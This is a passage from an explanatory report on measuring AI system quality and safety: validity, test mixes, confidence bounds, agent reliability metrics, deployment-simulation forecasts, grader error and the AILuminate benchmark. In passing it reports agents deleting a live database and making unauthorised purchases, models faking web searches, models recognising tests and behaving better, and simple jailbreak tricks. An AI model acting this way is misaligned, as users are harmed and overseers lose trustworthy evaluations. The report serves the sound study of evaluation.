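| Consequential | What happens once staff rely on the score? Might they make the chatbot refuse difficult questions? |

The proposal to evaluate programmes with shared tests depends most on criterion validity, especially whether a test predicts later outcomes. A shop could meet that requirement without settling what "trustworthiness" means. If a test's scores have predicted wrong answers to customers well over ten releases, the shop has good reason to use the test. But unless someone knows why the test works, the shop can't be sure it will still work after the supplier replaces the model.

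Claims about constructs need other checks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two that psychologists have long used. Tests of the same ability should produce similar results (*convergent validity*), and the results should distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). If three "safety" tests ranked ten models in unrelated orders, they could hardly all be measuring the same thing. If a safety test ranked the models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it might mainly be measuring how capable the models were.

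Many benchmark designers provide little evidence of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Keyword searches and automated screening reduced these to 522, and 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested
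- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks
- 17.1% used random sampling to choose at least some of their questions
- 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. It did not cover companies' private tests. The experts' judgements also varied. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

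Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how a convenient source of test questions can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The shop would have a similar problem if its staff wrote every test question in tidy, complete sentences.

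### The mix of cases

A system's *operational profile* is the range of inputs and situations that occur in real use, and how often each occurs. A test made up entirely of realistic questions can still give a wrong estimate of how often the system will fail if it contains them in different proportions from real use.

Suppose the shop is choosing between two chatbots. Routine questions are about where a parcel is, while hard ones involve partial refunds or several orders at once. Chatbot A fails on 1% of routine questions and 20% of hard ones. Chatbot B fails on 3% of routine questions and 8% of hard ones. The shop's test contains equal numbers of both types, but only 5% of customers' questions are hard.

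| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on routine questions | 1% | 3% |
| Failures on hard questions | 20% | 8% |
| Overall, in a test with 50% hard questions | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Overall, in use with 5% hard questions | 1.95% | 3.25% |

B looks almost twice as good in the test, but A makes fewer mistakes with customers. In use, 5% of questions are hard, and A fails on 20% of those and 1% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. A has the lower overall failure rate as long as fewer than one in seven questions is hard.

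The same reversal could occur when the shop evaluates its programme. If the programme led the shop to replace A with B, test failures would fall by almost half, but the share of customers' questions that the chatbot got wrong would rise by two-thirds.

B may still be the better choice, because it causes less damage overall once a mistake on a hard question does a little over three times as much damage as a mistake on a routine one.

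It is sensible to include many hard questions in a test, because a test with few of them would give a very uncertain failure rate for that type. But it is a mistake to report only the combined failure rate. If the shop publishes separate results for routine and hard questions, anyone who knows the real mix can recalculate the combined rate, and a buyer with different customers can use their own mix. A standard could require companies to report results by type and the operational profile they assumed.

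Recalculating corrects only the proportions of questions. If the hard questions staff invent are easier than the hard questions customers ask, the 8% will still be too low, whatever weight the shop gives it.

### What a test without failures can prove

A test can also be too small to detect rare failures. Suppose the chatbot answers all of *n* test questions correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the answers are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, evaluators usually look for the *p* that gives a 5% chance of a clean test:

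(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a test finds no mistakes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of questions, so the shop needed about 300 questions without a mistake to show a rate below 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the shop would need about three million questions without a mistake.

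The rule depends on several assumptions, and in practice each of them can fail:

- **The questions come at random from real use.** If 5% of customers' questions are hard, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 hard ones. Even if the chatbot gets them all right, its failure rate on hard questions could be as high as 18%.
- **The answers are independent.** If staff write 30 questions and reword each one ten times, and the chatbot treats every version alike, they have only 30 independent results. The limit is then almost 10%.
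- **The markers notice every failure.** If they notice only 60% of wrong answers, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%.
- **The system stays the same.** A new model or new instructions can change the failure rate, so the shop cannot assume that the limit still applies.

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could test such software for long enough to demonstrate the required reliability. According to Rabanser and colleagues, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule above, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

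Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if the only evidence is that software has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. They also doubted that evidence about how engineers had developed the software could provide the missing assurance.

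Most of the shop's failures are far more common than this. A chatbot that gets three answers in a thousand wrong will make about 30 mistakes in a test of 10,000 questions, which is enough to estimate its failure rate fairly well. The limit matters for rare, serious failures, such as revealing a customer's card details, which a programme may exist mainly to prevent.

### From one benchmark to similar questions

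Public benchmarks usually contain a fixed set of questions, and their results can describe performance either on those particular questions or on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

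Suppose a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 100 questions are a random sample of many similar ones, its generalized accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. Another such chatbot that gets 85 right is definitely better on this benchmark, but it might be no better on other questions of the same kind. Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state which accuracy they mean, because the two require different calculations.

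They also demonstrate a method called a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates how capable each AI system is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = capability − difficulty

A system with a capability of 1.5 would have an 82% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 38% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 2. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider population, so it can estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark.

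Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mainly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but less uncertain. This precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

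The difficulty estimates were only weakly related to how hard the GPQA question writers thought the questions were. So if the shop's staff use their own judgement to decide which questions are "hard" when choosing between chatbots A and B, they may put many that are hard for a chatbot in the routine group.

The analysis also distinguished variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which an average score does not do. The models tested scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. They tended to get the same table problems right or wrong each time, but more often answered the same logic question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another.

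Generalized accuracy still means accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the shop's customers ask about something else, a better statistical method will give the shop a more precise estimate of that accuracy, but not of how accurately the system answers its customers.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Inconsistent answers are especially troublesome when an AI agent acts without supervision. Suppose testers run two agents five times on each of 100 tasks. The first agent succeeds every time on 60 tasks and fails every time on the other 40. The second succeeds three times out of five on every task. Both agents average 60%, but the first agent's owner can find out which 40 tasks not to give it, while the second agent's owner can't predict when it will fail.

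Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as *outcome consistency*. They calculate (2 × success rate − 1)² for each task and average the results. The first agent scores 1, because its success rate on each task is either 0 or 1. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. It has a 99% chance of completing an average task at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of completing it all five times.

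Outcome consistency is one of 12 metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions:

- *Consistency*: whether an agent achieves the same outcome, takes the same types of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money on repeated runs.
- *Robustness*: how much accuracy it loses when tools break down, data formats change, or users phrase instructions differently.
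- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident on tasks it completes than on those it fails (*discrimination*), and a score that combines the two.
- *Safety*: how often it violates the rules, and how serious the violations are.

Calibration alone doesn't help an agent's owner decide which work to check. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is the same for the tasks it fails as for those it completes.

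Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also wrote five paraphrases of each task and introduced faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

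The improvement was uneven. Calibration got noticeably better, and the newest models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Most models handled broken tools well, but several became less accurate when the researchers reworded the instructions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

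Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier draft of their paper covering 14 models. According to the published paper, readers found a mistake in how an earlier version calculated this metric, so that range may no longer hold.

Faulty test tasks can also distort such results. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that solves a task correctly with high stated confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Predictability and safety scores improved for almost all agents once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

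The study shows that average accuracy leaves out important information, but it doesn't show how well the 12 metrics predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues consider three real cases: a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, a shopping agent that made an unauthorised purchase, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. They conclude that their metrics could have identified each weakness before release, but they made this argument after the events, when it was already clear what to look for. A stronger test would be to score many agents before release and see whether the low-scoring ones failed more often.

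The results may not carry over from one test to another. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page that accompanies the study, says that the same agent's scores vary substantially between benchmarks, so an agent that is reliable at open-ended research may struggle with customer service. The number of tasks also limits what the study can show. Rabanser and colleagues estimate in their blog post that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before inconsistency stopped mattering. Demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure.

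Repeated runs would be easy to add to a standard. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make them a basic requirement in its guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Companies can avoid many of these problems by taking test questions from real use and checking the predictions after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

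Researchers took a random sample of conversations with an older model, removed information that could identify users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they checked a sample of its real replies in the same way and compared the two rates.

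They also compared these forecasts with an existing OpenAI safety test, Challenging Prompts. This test also uses real messages, but only ones that had previously led a model to misbehave, so it does not reproduce the operational profile. The table shows five of the 27 comparisons, each between one model and its successor.

| Misbehaviour and models | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Forecast from replayed conversations, per 100,000 | Unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts |
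|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 13.2 → 11.4 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 7.7% → 0.0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

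Evaluating a safety programme with Challenging Prompts could have led to some badly wrong conclusions. Hateful replies fell by 87% on the test but by 53% in use. Help with non-violent wrongdoing disappeared on the test but fell by only 14% in use. Extremist replies became more than five times as common in use while the test result stayed the same, though they were so rare that chance may explain part of the increase. Both methods predicted a fall in sexual content, but its rate in use rose.

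Across all 27 comparisons, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations were right 12 times, while Challenging Prompts were right 7 times, about as often as guessing would be.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a strong correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For 11 of the 20 kinds, the replayed conversations gave better forecasts than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, but they were no better on average.

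The replayed conversations did better where rates changed most. They gave the more accurate forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Evaluators most want to detect the larger changes, although nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. They have since changed the software.

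The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release, and they later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. They say that their result against Challenging Prompts should therefore not count as confirmation. The same AI marker judged both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it missed half of all deceptive replies, the forecast and observed rates could match perfectly while both being half the true rate.

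Replaying real conversations may also make it harder for models to detect that they are being tested. Some recent models show signs of doing so, which could lead them to behave better than they would with customers. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to 5.4%.

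#### Actions, rare failures and outsiders

An agent's work is harder to replay than a conversation. If the shop's chatbot can issue refunds, the shop can't let an untested version repeat last month's refunds with real money, so it needs a simulated payment system that responds as the real one would.

Williams and colleagues tried something similar with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a language model to simulate the tools. A second model compared each simulated session with the original and tried to pick out the real one. At first, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

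Even samples this large can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For GPT-5.4, the researchers checked about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They could rule out only new kinds that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. A rate just below that limit would still produce more than 28,000 cases in a billion replies. The limit is almost seven times as high as 3 ÷ n because the researchers assumed their audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

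OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot obtain the private conversations this method needs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from this data differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use such data for a rough check, but would need the company's own conversations for a better one.

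#### Testing with real people

A company can also test a system with people before releasing it to everyone. NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing and red-teaming with field tests, in which people use a system in realistic scenarios. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the aim is partly to find effects that developers did not anticipate.

The shop could next stage the release by sending a random 5% of customers to the new chatbot and auditing conversations from both versions in the same weeks. This requires no simulation, but some customers will receive the new version's wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 5 failures per thousand from 3, the shop would need to audit about 15,600 conversations with each version.

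After several releases, the shop could compare its test results with its audits and adjust later test results accordingly. If audits usually found twice the failure rate that the test did, it could double the next test result. OpenAI's experience shows that this needs a reasonable amount of past data. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to convert Challenging Prompts scores into real rates, but the replayed conversations still gave better forecasts for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero on the test, so their scores could not be used to predict a change.

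A standard could require companies to record their expected failure rate before each release and publish the audited rate afterwards. Buyers would then know how large a test's errors usually are. In OpenAI's study, forecasts from recent conversations differed from the real rates by an average factor of 1.75. The shop hopes to show a smaller change, from 5 failures per thousand to 3, which is a factor of 1.67. With tests no more accurate than OpenAI's, it could rely on a measured improvement of that size only if the errors before and after the programme were similar enough to cancel out.

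## Whether results from different organisations can be compared

If a shop uses the same imperfect test before and after its programme, the test's errors may largely cancel out when it compares the two results. They won't cancel when it compares itself with a rival that tests its own chatbot with other questions or marks the answers more leniently. If the shop reports 3 failures per thousand and the rival reports 2, the gap could come entirely from the tests, and nobody can draw a conclusion about the two programmes until the shops have ruled that out.

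### Repeatable, reproducible and comparable

A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again by rerunning the test on the same system. It is *reproducible* if a different team gets it by following the same test description. Results for two systems are *comparable* if they are on the same scale, so that a difference between the numbers reflects a difference between the systems.

Suppose the shop's staff ask its chatbot 500 prepared questions on Monday and find 15 wrong answers, then ask them again on Tuesday and find 16. That is about as repeatable as a chatbot's results get. An outside laboratory then asks the same questions and finds 30 wrong answers, because its markers, unlike the shop's, count incomplete answers as wrong. Once the shop writes down its marking rule, the laboratory also finds 15. A rival's result of 10 wrong answers in 500 might be equally reproducible, but it would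 not be comparable with the shop's if all the rival's questions were about parcel tracking.

Most published AI test results lack the information needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none.

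For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Models tested by several organisations may not be typical, but the figure suggests that a score can depend as much on who reports it as on the model.

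### What testers have to hold fixed

Two teams can use a benchmark with the same name and still run different tests. A shared standard would have to specify at least seven details of the test, or require testers to report them.

| What to fix | How two testers might differ |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One tells the system to reason step by step, the other only asks the question. |
| Settings | One allows long reasoning before each answer, the other limits it to save money. |
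| Tools | One lets an agent search the web, the other does not. |
| Number of runs | One asks each question once, the other asks five times and keeps the best answer. |
| Grader | One uses people to mark the answers, the other uses a language model. |
| Scoring rule | One counts a missing answer as a failure, the other leaves it out. |
| Report format | One gives a single percentage, the other gives results by type of question with margins of error. |

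Epoch AI, a research group, gives measurements for several of these in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Popular testing programs run the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. When Epoch AI varied both the prompt and the temperature for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that range. Developers' own scores on it also generally match independent ones.

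Agents are harder to compare because their results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that runs an agent and gives it tools. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold altered results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface used to access the model also affects results. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short. Another host never received the correct instruction about how much reasoning to use, so the model did equally well at all three reasoning levels.

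The number of runs can change a result even more. The inconsistent agent in the earlier example scores 60% if testers count every attempt, and 99% if they count a task as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds.

### When the graders differ

Suppose two shops' chatbots each fail in 4% of test conversations, and each shop uses a different language model as its grader. The first grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The second catches 60% and never flags a good answer. The reported failure rate is:

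reported rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers flagged

The first shop's measured failure rate is 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 4.56%, and the second's is 0.04 × 0.60 = 2.4%. The second shop's chatbot appears to fail about half as often, although the chatbots are equally good and the second grader misses more failures.

If the shops know their graders' error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

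true rate = (reported rate − share of good answers flagged) ÷ (share of failures caught − share of good answers flagged)

The first shop gets (4.56% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 4%, and the second gets 2.4% ÷ 60% = 4%.

To measure the graders' error rates, people have to mark a sample of the same answers. If they find 50 failures and the second grader caught 30 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so the corrected failure rate could be from 3.3% to 5.2%. The sample should also come from the system under test, because a grader may be more lenient with one system's writing style than with another's.

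When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated share of wrong flags can greatly distort the corrected rate. If the first grader marked the chatbot whose true failure rate fell from 5 to 3 per thousand, the reported rate would fall from 14.5 to 12.7 per thousand, a drop of 12% when the true drop was 40%. If the shop then assumed that the grader wrongly flagged 1.2% of good answers when the real share was 1%, the corrected rate after the programme would be 0.75 per thousand instead of 3. The shop would have to check about 9,500 good answers by hand to estimate the share of wrong flags to within 0.2 percentage points. It would take less work to have a person review every answer the grader flags, about 127 in a test of 10,000. The shop would then only have to correct for missed failures.

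### AILuminate

AILuminate is an attempt to fix nearly all of these conditions at once. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium with more than 125 member organisations, working with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which tests how general-purpose chatbots respond to prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable content. The prompts cover 12 categories of hazard:

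- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards, which are acceptable in some uses: sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections.

#### The prompts and the evaluator

Three suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 prompts. MLCommons drew two sets at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for official grades. Some prompts imitate a user who asks for harmful material directly, and others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adapts to each reply.

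Several language models mark the answers together, which reduces the risk of bias towards systems from any one model's developer. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had labelled, using the majority label. It does not publish which models it uses or how it combines their ratings, because a developer who could copy the evaluator might use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score.

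#### The grades

The score is the percentage of answers that violate the rules. Every grade except the top one depends on how this score compares with a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the rules |
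| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

These bands are wide. On the scale published with MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a companion test of whether tricks can get round safeguards, "Good" covers systems that give violating answers 7.7% to 23.1% of the time. A supplier could cut its violations by almost two-thirds and keep the same grade.

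The reference score also changes over time. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers violate the rules and the reference score is 8%. The ratio is 1.25, which earns a grade of Good. The supplier's safety programme then reduces violations to 7%, but better small models bring the reference score down to 5%. The ratio is now 1.4, so the grade is still Good and the chatbot appears slightly worse. A buyer can use relative grades to compare current products, but anyone evaluating a programme needs the violation percentages, measured with the same version of the test.

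Ghosh and colleagues report that the evaluator is the largest source of error they have observed. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable answers. They argue that this affects grades much less than scores, because the evaluator marks the reference models in the same way.

But the errors may not fully cancel. Suppose a system truly violates the rules in 2% of answers and the reference in 8%. The ratio is 0.25, which should earn a grade of Very Good. An evaluator that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers would report 6.8% for the system and 12.2% for the reference, raising the ratio to 0.56 and lowering the grade to Good. An evaluator that wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of acceptable answers would also prevent a flawless system from being graded Excellent, unless someone corrected its mistakes.

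#### What a grade covers

An AILuminate grade describes a system's answers to single prompts designed to cause trouble. It does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, and the shop could not use it to find out whether its chatbot misquotes the return period. Even in the specialised advice category, markers check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A chatbot that recommends a dose passes if it adds that the user should consult a doctor and fails if it gives no disclaimer, whether or not the dose is right.

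Version 1.0 tests only one question and one answer at a time. MLCommons therefore leaves out hazards that need a longer exchange to detect, which it says include bias. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts and marking guidelines follow American cultural norms and that they held no public comment period.

The developers of an earlier version of AILuminate listed ways in which it could give users a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes BenchRisk, the benchmark-rating method that grew out of their list. Ghosh and colleagues published a similar list for version 1.0, with the remedies they had and had not adopted. They had not taken prompts from real chatbot use or compared their own prompts with such a sample. AILuminate can rank systems on a common scale, but it therefore doesn't show how often each one causes trouble for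 customers.

MLCommons has since expanded this family of tests. Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts and 109 models tested. The safety tests are in English, French and Chinese, and a group is working on agents.

### A label that is still planned

In February 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and others. MLCommons presented it as a way to supply the measurements that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. One part of the programme would let developers run practice and official tests as a service before release. Another would summarise the results in a risk label for managers and buyers. The third would help organisations build tests for particular regions, languages and industries.

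The label would help buyers, who now have to interpret each supplier's own figures. But it would also simplify a score and its uncertainty even further, and MLCommons did not say in the announcement which results would earn which label.

In its announcement, MLCommons described all three parts as plans and invited organisations to register their interest. In mid-September 2026, its website menu listed pages for its benchmarks and a financial services working group, but none for the assurance programme. This is weak evidence that the programme had not opened to customers.

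### Guidance for testers

Governments have concentrated on how to run benchmarks and left organisations to choose which ones to run. On 30 January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and it accepted comments until 31 March. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

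A group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU then built on this draft. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had all tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. NIST said the aim was to explore methodological problems rather than produce new safety findings. The group published its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

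*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes between marking answers and obtaining them. Marking should always be the same for every system. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each system's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The two shops should therefore use the same grader and marking rule. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to compare. To compare the chatbots that customers use, each shop should keep its own normal instructions and settings.

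The institutes also recommend that evaluators check automated graders against human judgements, record the model version and settings, and keep complete logs. Evaluators should never adjust prompts using the questions that produce the final result. As a rule of thumb, the institutes suggest using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test. With 500 questions, the final test would have at most 150. If a chatbot fails on 5% of them, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. A shop that wants to measure a low failure rate should therefore keep far more questions for the final test.

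Members of the network have also published advice on reporting evaluations. The AI Security Institute recommends describing each evaluation separately. ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to give readers enough information to understand and use the results responsibly.

These practices would remove many of the accidental differences in the table of seven. But the international document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of agents, of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, as well as the interpretation of results. Two organisations could follow it in full and still choose entirely different benchmarks.

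NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) goes further by supplying the test itself. Organisations contribute data that nobody else has seen, developers submit models, and NIST tests every model on the same data with the same measures. NIST (2026) set out the plan on 24 July, and plans to expand to hundreds of tests and publish scores with their uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests and results from a single model, so models could not yet be compared. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting models to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

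### Standard or tailored tests

A buyer comparing ten suppliers wants them all to take the same test. But the employer with the CV tool may care most about warehouse applicants who have taken career breaks, and a general benchmark is unlikely to include them.

Benchmark makers argue that standards bodies can set goals but cannot supply the measurements. MLCommons presents its benchmarks as the link between ISO's qualitative requirements and the figures that developers and buyers need. It points to safety ratings for new cars, where five-star models grew from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86%, though that figure doesn't measure injuries. The companies behind the assurance programme would also benefit from a single label, since each supplier could take one official test instead of answering every customer's questionnaire. Some of these companies, such as Google and Microsoft,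 develop their own AI models, so they have an interest in what the test contains.

NIST takes a position in between. It describes automated benchmarks as a common tool, particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective. In its material on AITE, it says that data reflecting the actual application are essential. NIST AI 200-2, its framework for designing assessments, lets each organisation decide what to measure.

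Civil rights and civil society organisations responded to AI 800-2 in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praising NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asking it to strengthen and expand the work. A shared benchmark may be too narrow for such groups if it leaves out discrimination. For example, an employer's chatbot could discourage older applicants and still earn a good AILuminate grade, because version 1.0 does not test for bias. If buyers treated that grade as a complete measure of responsibility, employers would have less reason to look for the problem.

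Besides preventing comparison, tailored tests let the organisation that designs them decide what to leave out. For example, an employer that suspects its CV tool treats career breaks unfairly could design a careful test that doesn't cover them.

One compromise is for every organisation to take the same core test under the same conditions and add questions for its own use. AILuminate already works partly this way. An organisation may leave out a contextual hazard that does not apply to it, and MLCommons had the Indian group Tattle write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes, with help from social workers, journalists and psychologists. Machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture had limited the prompts from the main suppliers. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the planned document on testing generative text systems, could help testers agree on what the core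 test should cover, but it would not supply the questions.

Organisations would have to report the two parts separately. Suppose two shops each ask their chatbot 1,000 core questions and 1,000 of their own.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, core questions | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
| Wrong answers, own questions | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |
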